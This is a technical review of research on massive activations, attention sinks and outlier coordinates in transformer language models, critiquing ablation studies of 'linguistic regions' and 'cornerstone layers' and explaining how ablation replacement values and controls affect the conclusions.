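A model doesn't fundamentally need sinks or massive activations if it can learn as well without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained many versions of their seven-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time.

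| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Output of each block also normalised | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with only queries and keys normalised at the input to attention | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Context-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Context-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
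| Constant gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Older feed-forward block without gating (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention blocks in place of all feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately with the function $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, so a large value in one coordinate can't shrink the others. Without that effect, a massive activation can't produce a nearly constant vector, and activations stay small. Attention sinks still become more common, so something else must give the first token a distinctive key.

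The last two rows show that large activations can develop without feed-forward blocks. In trained Llama models, the feed-forward block writes the massive activations in one or two steps, but a model without any feed-forward blocks still builds up values of several hundred over many layers.

Another approach is to give the model the constant it would otherwise have to build. Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key and a learned value to each head, which every token can attend to in addition to the text. Massive activations did not form in models with these biases, but Owen and colleagues found that key and value biases do not always prevent them. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a learned softmax term instead. Qiu and colleagues saw neither sinks nor massive activations in that model, but they found that outlier dimensions persist.

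Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained their own series of two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. Their results give less support for simply removing the outliers.

| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Sigmoid instead of SiLU in the feed-forward block | 1,300 | 1.975 |
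| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| DynamicTanh, gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
| DynamicTanh, gates on attention and after each DynamicTanh | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, gate after each RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Every version that suppressed the outliers without a replacement ended with a higher loss than the standard model, while the versions that kept RMSNorm and added gates ended with a lower loss. In a larger, 24-billion-parameter model that already had gated attention, adding gates after the normalisation raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79.

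The two groups' results differ most on DynamicTanh. It did not hurt performance in the experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, but in those by Qiu and colleagues it raised the loss by 0.252, which makes perplexity about 29% higher. Learning rates may explain much of this difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but their plain DynamicTanh model failed at 0.001 and above and converged only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained every version at 0.0003, well below the rates that failed. Outliers may therefore affect how fast a model can safely be trained more than what it can learn.

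### Function or by-product

Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers serve to rescale everything else through softmax and RMSNorm. For RMSNorm, the learned gains are good evidence. In one of their models, coordinate 304 was large for nearly all tokens, but its gain was as low as 0.004, while most other gains were close to 1. The coordinate therefore contributed fully to the divisor, and the gain then removed almost all of it from the result. A coordinate that carried information for the next block would probably not have such a small gain. The pattern is much weaker in McClendon and colleagues' small model, where the largest coordinates have gains of 0.65 to 0.84 and typical ones have gains of about 1.25.

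Qiu and colleagues showed that the large values need not be in the residual stream by adding a learned vector that multiplies each coordinate just before RMSNorm. With this vector, the largest activation in their gated two-billion-parameter model fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss decreased slightly. A few entries of the vector became large, so the outliers had moved from the activations into the weights.

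Shi and colleagues also treat sinks as functional. When they partly masked the input that produces the sink in Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose slightly, for instance from 86.69% to 87.54% on a set of science questions. They conclude that it is better to weaken sinks than to remove them, but gains this small are weak evidence for a general rule.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues consider massive activations an accident of the pre-norm design. They point out that the size of these activations has little to do with how good the model is. Training for twice as long improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5, while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. Turning off weight decay tripled the largest activation and made the model slightly worse. They also argue that either massive activations or attention sinks can be suppressed alone without worsening perplexity.

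The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because both sets of results fit the view that a model benefits from some way to adjust the strength of its attention heads, and that a token with values in the thousands is one of several ways to provide it. Most of the models that lost their sinks without performing worse had received a gate that serves the same function, and normalising each block's output is also a form of rescaling. The size and location of these large values look like by-products. The models trained only on late positions are an exception that neither side explains well, since they had few sinks, no gates and ordinary perplexity.

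### Whether massive activations cause sinks

Several papers from 2026, including *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, still describe sinks as a consequence of massive activations. The evidence comes from experiments on trained models, such as the one on Llama 3 8B in which the sinks disappeared once the first feed-forward block stopped writing to the BOS token.

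*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more targeted test in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Coordinate 894 of the first token is normally 8.81 when it enters the feed-forward block that writes the massive activations. Setting it to −7.5 or lower eliminated the massive activations and reduced average attention to the first token in the next block from 0.89 to 0.46. Values of −2.5 or higher changed neither. The massive activations thus account for about half of the attention to the first token in that block.

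The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear across layers is consistent with a causal role for the activations but doesn't prove one. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* compares the layer where activations grow most with the layer where attention to the first token grows most. The activation jump comes two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. At least 54 early heads in Llama 3 8B form sinks before any massive activation exists, and this method would miss such sinks because it finds only the largest jump.

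The evidence against a necessary link between massive activations and attention sinks comes mainly from models trained differently. DynamicTanh and V-scale both shrink the massive activations but leave the sinks in place. A small pilot in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate cut the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, while attention to the sink fell by 17%, no more than the variation between seeds. The paper also cites a published ablation in which a gate on the value vectors reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, with 29.7% of attention still on the first token. The ICML 2026 version of *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) calls the co-occurrence largely an artefact of the architecture.

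*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that removing the sink token's value vector can bring the sinks back even with no massive activations. If so, removing massive activations from a trained model may destroy the sinks partly through the value vector, not only through the key.

Most of these results are compatible if we distinguish a trained model from its training process. In a trained Llama model, the massive activations produce a key that matches the queries of many heads, so removing these activations removes most of the sinks. During training, the sinks seem to cause the massive activations by concentrating gradients on one token, whose activations grow in response. A different architecture can have sinks without massive activations.

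Massive activations can also occur when few heads have sinks, which is harder to explain. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues left the first 1,024 positions out of the loss, only 13% of the heads had a sink, yet the largest activation reached 38,470, ten times the usual value. The model should have had many sinks if massive activations always produced them, and only small activations if massive ones grew only in response to sinks. A few very strong sinks might have produced enough gradient pressure to explain the large activations, but counting the heads above a threshold can't show whether they did.

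### Why a trained model needs what training could have avoided

Ablation and training experiments measure different costs. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of a model trained with outliers, and let $L_{\text{with}}$ and $L_{\text{without}}$ be the loss when the outliers are present and when they are absent. Ablation keeps the weights fixed. Training without outliers lets the weights adapt, so in the ideal case it finds the best weights for the new situation:

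$$\min_\theta L_{\text{without}}(\theta) - L_{\text{with}}(\theta^*) \;\le\; L_{\text{without}}(\theta^*) - L_{\text{with}}(\theta^*)$$

The left side is the performance lost by training without outliers, and the right side is the performance lost by ablating them. The left side can't be larger, because the ablated model is one of the models without outliers, and the best of those is at least as good. An ablation therefore gives only an upper limit on how much performance a model must lose if it never has outliers, and that limit can be far too high. Removing BERT's two outlier coordinates after fine-tuning lowered its sentence similarity score by 44.1 points, but removing them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.6.

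The gap arises because the other weights have adapted to the outliers. In a trained LLaMA2-7B, the heads' queries match one key, the sink token's value vectors are small because the heads attend to it so much, and late blocks write values of the right size to cancel the massive activations. These weights stay fixed when a researcher zeroes the activations, but they can change if training continues. When McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that write the largest activation in their small model and resumed training for a few hundred steps, the activation began to grow back.

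The inequality assumes that training finds the best weights, but sometimes it doesn't. Good models with activations capped at 100 may well exist, since Qiu and colleagues trained gated models with a lower cap. Without the gates, however, their usual training recipe could not produce one.

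## Checking whether a located function is really an outlier

Many studies use ablation to locate an ability in a model. Researchers score every part of the model by importance, remove the highest-scoring parts and see performance collapse. As a control, they remove the same number of parts at random. If that does little harm, they conclude that the highest-scoring parts hold the ability.

Removing the parts of a model that store an ability should ruin performance, but so should removing parts that only keep massive activations or attention sinks in place. Because a collapse is about equally likely in both cases, it doesn't show that the removed parts store the ability.

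The scoring makes this problem worse. If a part's score is the rise in loss when it is removed, any part that maintains the outliers will score highly, whatever ability the researchers were looking for, because removing it raises the loss on every text. Scores based on the size of weights or activations have a similar bias. A random control, however, will usually miss these parts, since there are only a handful among millions.

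### The "core linguistic region" of LLaMA-2

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, looked for a counterpart to the brain areas that process language. They further trained LLaMA-2 7B and 13B on six languages and recorded how much each weight changed relative to its original value. They reasoned that all human languages share basic rules, so the weights that encode those rules should hardly change. Perturbing the 1% of weights that had changed least raised perplexity on Chinese text to 71,138 in the 7B model and 62,192 in the 13B model. Perturbing a random 1% left it at 6.8 and 6.0, respectively.

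A weight often shows a small relative change just because it is large. If training moves two weights by 0.0005 each, a weight of 1 changes by 0.05% and a weight of 0.01 changes by 5%. The Adam optimiser moves most weights by similar amounts, so if the researchers used it, their "least changed" weights were probably in large part the biggest ones.

The follow-up study, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, ranked the weights by their effect on the loss $L$ instead. The importance of a weight $\theta_j$ is the change in loss when it becomes zero, which they estimated from the gradient:

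$$I_j = \left|L(\theta) - L(\theta \mid \theta_j = 0)\right| \approx \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

They added up the scores from the six languages and zeroed the top 3% of the weights in each matrix. The table shows perplexities for the 7B model in four of the 30 languages they tested.

| Language | Intact | Top 3% zeroed | Bottom 3% zeroed | Random 3% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
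| Arabic | 6.77 | 127,208 | 6.77 | 7.90 |
| Chinese | 8.65 | 295,356 | 8.57 | 9.84 |
| Vietnamese | 5.82 | 40,127 | 5.82 | 6.61 |
| English | 7.65 | 16,573 | 7.65 | 8.36 |

Perplexity rose above 40,000 in both model sizes for all 11 languages in the paper's main table, which leaves out English. The researchers call this a complete loss of linguistic competence and conclude that the region encodes that competence. But they measured the damage only as perplexity on text, so the experiment could not have shown whether the region serves language specifically or everything the model does.

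The important weights clustered in certain rows and columns, so the researchers also tested single coordinates. In the 13B model, they overwrote one coordinate at a time in the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward block. Of the coordinates they tried, 2100 and 4743 did by far the most damage. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that model's massive activations at these same two coordinates. Two coordinates drawn at random from the model's 5,120 would match this pair about once in 13 million draws.

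The match occurs because overwriting a coordinate in every layer also overwrites it in layer 4, where the feed-forward block writes the massive activations.

For the 7B model, both papers list coordinate 2533, but Sun, Chen and colleagues give the second coordinate as 1415, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give it as 1512. Neither paper explains the difference. It could be a misprint, or 1512 could be an outlier by some other definition. Running the model once would show which of these two coordinates holds a massive activation.

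### One normalisation weight

Zhao and colleagues changed a single parameter in the 13B model, the learned gain for coordinate 2100 in the normalisation before the second layer's attention block. Resetting it to 1, its value before training, raised perplexity on Chinese text from 5.865 to 83,224. Multiplying it by 10 instead raised perplexity to 4,363, and multiplying it by 4 raised perplexity to 258. Perplexity barely changed when they reset the gain for coordinate 2800 or 4200, or the gain for coordinate 2100 one layer earlier.

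Sun, Chen and colleagues mistakenly cite this experiment as setting the gain to zero, when it reset the gain to 1. The difference matters because multiplying the gain by larger factors did more harm. If the learned gain is below 0.1, resetting it to 1 increases it even more than those multiplications did, and all three results fit a pattern in which larger increases do more harm. In that case the model fails because too much of coordinate 2100 reaches the attention block, not because it has lost anything. This is plausible, since the outlier coordinate that Qiu and colleagues examined had a gain far below 0.1. But the papers' tables don't give the learned value for coordinate 2100, and if it is well above 1, resetting it would be a reduction.

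The link to massive activations is also less direct than the shared index suggests, because the edited gain is in layer 2 and massive activations first appear after layer 4. Changing the gain may prevent them from forming, or it may damage the model in some other way, and we can't tell which from perplexity alone.

### What retraining restored

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the 7B model could recover. They zeroed the top 1% of its weights and then trained it on Chinese text only. In one version training could change the zeroed weights, and in the other they were frozen at zero. As a control, they zeroed and froze the lowest-ranked 1%. The table shows perplexity on English text.

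| Chinese training samples | Top 1% zeroed, free to change | Top 1% zeroed and frozen | Bottom 1% zeroed and frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,244,070 | 4,244,070 | 14.0 |
| 2,000 | 14.4 | 158,431 | 14.5 |
| 50,000 | 31.6 | 12,455 | 29.0 |
| 200,000 | 449 | 5,302 | 488 |

The quick recovery in the second column is better evidence that the region did not store English than that it encodes competence in many languages. The researchers draw the second conclusion and think the model rebuilds that competence in place. But two thousand samples of Chinese can't teach a model English, so its knowledge of English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights. The zeroed weights contributed something that every language needs and that a little training on any one of them can restore.

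A constant would fit that description, since McClendon and colleagues saw a deleted outlier begin to grow back once training resumed. A processing step shared by all languages would also fit, so the retraining result narrows the possible explanations but doesn't single out the outliers.

### Sparing the outlier coordinates

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues checked whether two coordinates, 2100 and 4743, might explain all their results. They ranked whole rows and columns of the weight matrices and removed the top ones, then repeated the removal but kept those two coordinates. Each cell below gives the 13B model's perplexity after the first removal, then after the second. The intact model's perplexity is about 5.9.

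| What they removed | 1 per matrix | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates in feed-forward blocks | 155 / 6.1 | 33,996 / 6.7 | 32,573 / 8.1 | 524,868 / 45 |
| Residual-stream coordinates in attention blocks | 18 / 14 | 313 / 64 | 526 / 163 | 5,841 / 2,675 |
| Dimensions inside the attention heads | 10.9 / 10.9 | 44 / 44 | 34 / 30 | 119 / 121 |
| Head dimensions and feed-forward output coordinates | 5,218 / 11 | 37,344 / 78 | 41,841 / 591 | 62,580 / 513,998 |

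(Another table in the paper gives 465,740 instead of 62,580 for the last row. The lower figure is suspiciously close to the 7B model's 62,760, so it may be a copying error.)

For the feed-forward blocks, the first row contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the other dimensions in the region are also critical and that all of them are tightly interrelated. Removing five coordinates adds 8.6 to the loss per token, but only 0.3 when the two outlier coordinates are spared, so those two caused nearly all of the damage. Even with ten removed, sparing these two avoids over 80% of the added loss.

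The evidence against the outlier explanation is much stronger for attention. Removing ten coordinates from the attention blocks still raises perplexity to 2,675 when the outliers, 2100 and 4743, are left in place, whereas removing ten random coordinates has no effect. Something other than the two outliers clearly matters in these blocks.

The function of the removed coordinates may not be linguistic. The study calls every coordinate except those two "non-outlier", but Sun, Chen and colleagues found 25 other outlier dimensions in this model using the activation-based definition. The removed coordinates could include several of them, and Dettmers and colleagues had already shown that removing such dimensions seriously harms GPT-style models. Comparing the two lists of coordinates would quickly show whether they overlap.

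The third row has a similar gap. Protecting coordinate 2100 of the residual stream does not protect the dimensions inside a head, which is presumably why the two numbers in each cell are so close. Those dimensions may include the ones that match queries to the sink token's key. If so, removing them would weaken the attention sinks even if every massive activation stayed intact.

The last row is harder to explain. With the outliers spared, removing ten head dimensions raised perplexity to 121 and the feed-forward edit raised it to 45, but the combined edit raised it to 513,998. In the 7B model, with coordinates 1512 and 2533 spared, the separate edits gave perplexities of 26 and 7.7, but a combined edit of only three dimensions gave 57,308. If 1415 is the right index, the 7B experiment may have removed one of the coordinates it was supposed to protect. But the feed-forward edit had the same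 protection and did little harm, so a wrong index can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence supports the modest claim that the model depends on more than two coordinates, particularly in attention, but it doesn't show that these weights encode language. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also did not repeat their main experiment, which removed 3% of all weights, with the outliers left in place.

The outlier explanation has been only partly tested. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced only the massive activations at dimensions 2100 and 4743 with their means, which did no harm. Neither group replaced all the values in the region with their means.

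One practical finding does not depend on what the region does. When the researchers trained the 7B model further on Arabic at a high learning rate, its perplexity on Chinese rose to 563. When they froze the top 5% of the weights, it rose only to 91, and the model learned Arabic just as well. They did not try freezing a random 5%, however, so part of the benefit may come from freezing any weights at all.

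### Regions for single languages

The same study contains a more convincing case of localisation. For each of the six languages, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues selected the top 1% of the weights, excluded any that also ranked in the top or bottom 1% for one of the other five, and zeroed the rest of the selection. The table gives the 7B model's perplexities before and after zeroing.

| Region zeroed | Target language | Related languages | Korean |
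|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6.8 → 135.0 | Persian 6.5 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 5.4 |
| Spanish | 17.1 → 64.5 | Italian 14.9 → 27.0, Portuguese 15.3 → 26.9 | 5.0 → 5.2 |
| Russian | 12.1 → 41.4 | Ukrainian 9.4 → 22.6 | 5.0 → 5.1 |
| Vietnamese | 5.8 → 27.8 | None tested | 5.0 → 5.3 |

Discarding the overlap between the languages' regions excludes the weights that every language depends on, which should include most of the weights behind the outliers. Ablating what remains does selective damage. The loss of massive activations can't explain this, because the model depends on them as much for Korean as for Arabic, so these regions pass the check for the outlier confound.

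Arabic and Persian share a script, as do Russian and Ukrainian, so the weights in these regions could still handle characters rather than a language's grammar or meaning.

The test on exam questions is also weak. It can't show that the model lost any knowledge, because the intact model did little better than guessing on the Arabic questions. Removing the Arabic region lowered accuracy on ArabicMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in Arabic, from 25.6% to 1.5%, while accuracy on the English MMLU fell only from 42.5% to 39.3%. But the Arabic score covers only questions whose correct answer is not A, and the average probability of answering A rose from 0.36 to 0.64. A score so far below guessing suggests that the model was choosing A almost every time.

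### Removing single layers

Removing layers is a much coarser edit, but it raises the same problem. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) removed one attention or feed-forward block at a time, leaving the residual stream unchanged at that point. In each of three models, they found three blocks that mattered far more than the rest, which they called cornerstone layers. The table shows drops averaged over six question-answering tests, with blocks numbered from 0, as in the paper.

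| Model | Cornerstone layers | Drop when one is removed | Drop for other blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, FF 0, FF 1 | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, FF 0, FF 3 | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Attention 0, FF 0, FF 1 | 23.5% | 1.3% |

To identify these layers, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a player's contribution over many possible teams. For a block $i$ and a set $S$ of other blocks that remain in the model, the contribution is

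$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

where $v$ is the model's accuracy. The three cornerstone layers of Llama 3 8B received 29.1% of the total, although three of 64 blocks would get 4.7% if all were equal. Averaging over teams corrects for overlap between blocks. It does not separate a block that processes information from one that writes an essential constant, since both would contribute to nearly every team.

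Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi hypothesize that cornerstone layers process the token embeddings and that all later layers depend on the result. They leave this for others to test.

Another possible explanation, at least for Llama 3 8B, is that two of the three cornerstone layers are blocks that the massive activations depend on. FF 1 (FF 2 when counting from 1) is the model's step-up block, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* identified FF 0's output to the BOS token as necessary for both the massive activations and the sinks.

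Attention 0 could belong with them, because the blocks before the step-up block have to turn the first token's vector towards the direction that triggers it. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B the first token's direction was already rigid before the layer that amplifies it. Removing attention 0 might therefore leave the step-up block with nothing to amplify.

Mixtral also fits. Its massive activations first appear in the second layer, which is where its third cornerstone layer is located according to the paper's table (the text gives a different number). Mixtral also kept some of its ability in five of the six tests when it lost a cornerstone layer. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi attribute this to its many expert blocks, which might keep it from relying too much on any single one. Oh and colleagues saw similar resilience when they zeroed only the units behind Mixtral's massive activations.

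None of these studies tests whether outliers explain cornerstone layers, so that explanation remains a hypothesis, as does the original one. Removing a whole early block changes every token's representation, and the changes to ordinary tokens could be enough to cause the collapse. The experiment on the BOS token in Llama 3 8B isolates the effect of the outliers, but its published results cover attention and entropy, not accuracy. Removing the block for every token except the first would isolate the effect of the changes to ordinary tokens.

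*Llama SLayer 8B* (2024), a study on adding knowledge to a model, also uses layer removal to decide where to intervene. In Llama2-7B and Mistral 7B, it treats the layers whose removal lowers accuracy most as the most critical. It reports that models with a deleted or inserted layer scored zero on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test, and takes this as evidence that they had lost the ability to reason. But a model that can no longer write coherent text also scores zero on both, so these scores alone don't show a loss of reasoning. The study then used multiple-choice questions, which can fail to reveal that a model has lost the ability to write coherently.

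### Signs of the confound

Five signs suggest that an ablation has hit the outliers and not the function under study. Each of them has other possible causes.

| Sign | In the work on the core linguistic region | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Every task fails at once | Perplexity soared in all 30 languages | Loss of anything all tasks share, such as the token embeddings |
| The same parts rank highest for every input | Built in, since the ranking adds up six languages | A component that does a general job |
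| The output turns to nonsense | Strings such as "tet tet at tete" after one gain was multiplied by 4 | Any edit that takes the hidden state far from what the model saw in training |
| A constant restores performance | True of the massive activations at 2100 and 4743; untested for the region | A component whose output happens not to vary in the test texts |
| Random controls are far smaller in magnitude | Likely, since the researchers did not match controls by size | Parts that are large because their function requires it |

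The first three signs overlap so much that they hardly count as separate evidence. A model that produces nonsense will fail every task, and a ranking based on the loss will then put the same components at the top for every input. Deleting a component that really processes grammar would also produce all three signs, because every text needs grammar.

The fourth sign is the most informative, but it depends on the test texts. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the text is in Chinese and silent otherwise. On a test set entirely in Chinese, its output would be constant, and replacing it with the average would do no harm. A researcher could mistake it for a fixed bias, although it carries the kind of information that researchers studying language regions are looking for. Adding a second language to the test set would expose the error.

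A mismatch in magnitude shows that the control is weak, but it doesn't show what the target does. In the layer experiments, for example, most of the other blocks probably add little to the outlier coordinates, judging by the measurements of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Removing one of those blocks therefore can't show how much harm losing a large constant does, or whether that loss is what makes a cornerstone layer important. The same question applies to the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues identified.

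A missing sign doesn't rule out an outlier either. OLMo-7B still answered most ARC-Easy questions correctly without its super weights, and hybrid models kept most of their physical reasoning ability without their spikes. A researcher who expected removing outliers to damage every task equally would have wrongly ruled them out in both cases.

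## Designing ablations with the right replacement values and controls

Anyone who ablates part of a model has to choose a replacement value and a control to compare the damage against. Both choices are harder for outliers than for ordinary components.

### How far each replacement moves a value

Suppose an activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a set of texts. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between its original value and the replacement is

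$$\text{zero: } \sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma, \qquad \text{resample: } \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

Resampling has the factor $\sqrt{2}$ because the original and replacement values vary independently. The table applies these formulas to the means and standard deviations that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B.

| Activation | Mean | Standard deviation | Zero | Mean ablation | Resample |
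|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest massive activation | 2,556.8 | 141 | 2,561 | 141 | 199 |
| Activation of median size | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

For the ordinary activation, the three methods differ little, and zeroing changes the value less than resampling does. For the massive activation, zeroing moves the value 18 times as far as mean ablation does. The choice of method determines whether LLaMA2 keeps working or collapses when its massive activations are ablated, but a researcher who has compared the methods only on ordinary neurons could conclude that the choice hardly matters.

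The distance between a replacement value and the original only roughly predicts how much the replacement disrupts the model. If a neuron is near 0 on English text and near 10 on Chinese text, its mean over both is about 5, a value it may never take. Resampling always inserts a value the neuron does produce, but that value can contradict the rest of the computation, for example by indicating Chinese while every other component indicates English.

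### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a replacement that keeps such side effects as small as possible. Optimal ablation sets the component to the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's prediction on input $x$ with component $A$ set to $a$, and the loss $L$ compares it with the prediction $M(x)$ of the intact model.

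Like zero, mean and resample ablation, optimal ablation removes all information about the current input, so lost information can't explain why one of these methods does more harm than another. No constant does less harm than $a^*$, and neither does resampling, because its expected loss is an average over many constants. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing, the false signal that the replacement sends to later layers.

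In their test, spoofing accounted for most of the measured damage. They ablated GPT-2 small's attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

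They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical sentence with different names. Counterfactual ablation removes only what differs between the two sentences, so it rarely produces an incoherent state, but it requires suitable sentence pairs for every task. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907. Mean and resample ablation reached about 0.83, and zero ablation 0.590.

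There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts at the mean over the task's inputs and runs for up to 1,000 steps with an initial learning rate of 0.001. It stops early if the validation loss hasn't improved for 150 steps.

Optimal ablation would assign almost no importance to the massive activations of LLaMA2-13B, since replacing them with their means already does no harm. This is a good measure of how much the activations reveal about the text, but not of whether the model can run without them. A paper that reports only one ablation method should state which of the two it measures.

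### The pooled-mean trap

"Mean ablation" is ambiguous until one knows what the researchers averaged over. Suppose a coordinate holds 2,557 at the first token of every text and roughly zero at the other 1,023 tokens. The mean over all texts and positions is

$$\frac{2{,}557 + 1{,}023 \times 0}{1{,}024} \approx 2.5$$

Replacing the coordinate with this pooled mean at every token lowers its value at the first token from 2,557 to 2.5, which is nearly the same as setting it to zero. At the other 1,023 tokens, the value rises from about 0 to 2.5, five times the size assumed for ordinary coordinates in the earlier RMSNorm example.

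Suppose the researcher does the same to a second coordinate, which holds −1,507 at the first token and has a pooled mean of about −1.5. After RMSNorm, the two coordinates of the intact first token are 55.1 and −32.5. After the ablation, they are about 5.0 and −2.9 at every token, including the first. Since these two coordinates produce the sink token's key, the first token keeps only about 9% of that key, and every other token has about the same amount added to its own key.

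A position-specific mean avoids this by averaging each position separately. The first token keeps its usual value of 2,557, and the others keep their usual values near zero. Li and Subramani used this method to check their results on circuits.

Averaging by position works only if the sink is always at the same position. LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break. If a tenth of the texts have their first full stop at position 12, with an activation of 800, the mean at that position is about 80. Replacing activations with that mean would remove 90% of the massive activation in those texts and add a false activation of 80 in the others. Left padding causes a similar problem because the first real token's position then depends on the length of the text. The solution is to average by role, as Owen and colleagues did in part, with separate means for the first token,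 the first delimiter and everything else.

Resampling requires the same care because drawing each token's replacement from a random position in another text will almost certainly remove the first token's massive activation. It also has a 63% chance of giving at least one of the other 1,023 tokens a misplaced value of about 2,557.

Optimal ablation has the same problem if it uses one constant for all positions, because no single number is right for both the sink token and the other tokens. Separate constants help, but the search also has to start near the right value. Adam, for example, moves a number by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, 1,000 steps would change the constant by about 1, so a search that started at 2.5 would not get near 2,557.

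| Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps | When it creates unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Information and constant | Nothing | When the usual value is far from zero |
| Pooled mean | Information and differences between positions | The average over all tokens | When a few tokens have extreme values |
| Position-specific mean | Information about the particular text | The usual value at each position | When sinks move, or the mean falls between two typical values |
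| Resample, same position | Information about the particular text | Realistic values | When the new value contradicts the other components |
| Optimal | Information about the particular text | Whichever constant does least harm | Least often, if the search succeeds |

The reference texts should be mixed, because a mean over arithmetic problems alone would preserve the signal that the text is arithmetic. The test texts in the earlier example of a neuron that signals Chinese should be mixed for the same reason.

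### Matching controls by magnitude

It is usually easy to match a control to the target in number and layer, but McClendon and colleagues found that a mismatch in size can create an effect that looks specific to a massive activation.

One study doubled the weights that write the largest activation in a 51-million-parameter model, then continued training for up to 300 steps. Training pulled the enlarged activation back towards its old size, and did so less for a random coordinate with equally large weights. This suggested that training regulates the massive activation differently. But the control matched the target only in the size of its weights, and its activation was much smaller.

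They then compared two edits that increased the root-mean-square size of the sink token's vector by the same amount. One doubled the largest activation alone, while the other enlarged the 16 largest coordinates together. The first changed the vector's direction 11 times as much, yet 300 steps of training removed 73% of the excess size in one case and 71% in the other. For a small random coordinate, the figure was about 20%. The apparent special treatment was therefore an effect of size. (These percentages describe recovery during further training, not damage from an ablation.)

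A second check required no training. Theory predicts that the gradient at the sink token falls as the token's root-mean-square size grows, so their product should stay about the same whichever coordinate one removes. The product was 0.94 without the largest activation and between 0.89 and 0.95 without the other large ones.

Researchers can also match using a trend. They fit a line to the property of interest against magnitude for ordinary coordinates, then check whether the outlier lies off it. McClendon and colleagues warn against fitting the line to the next-largest coordinates, which are close enough to the outlier to distort the fit and make an ordinary value look exceptional. They also require at least ten coordinates per group, because they twice saw clear differences in smaller samples disappear.

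All this depends on having coordinates of comparable size. The 51-million-parameter model has them because its outliers aren't well separated from the rest, but LLaMA2-13B has no such coordinates. The results therefore can't show that massive activations in large models are nothing special.

In a model with isolated outliers, a control can match the edit instead of the component. For example, moving the activation of 2,557 to another coordinate of the same token changes the vector's direction but not its length. If the model still collapses, the vector's length can't be the whole explanation.

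### An audit of attention-head ablation

Ablation code may not remove the intended component, so this is worth checking before choosing controls. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an error in existing code for zeroing single attention heads in GPT-2 small.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. An output projection then combines them into the 768 numbers that the attention block adds to the residual stream:

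$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

Removing head 3 means setting $z_3$ to zero before this step. The faulty code instead zeroed the third group of 64 numbers in the output. Every head contributes to those numbers, so the code removed a small part of each of the 12 heads' contributions and left most of head 3's in place.

Huang ran both versions on a copying task in which the model is given four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

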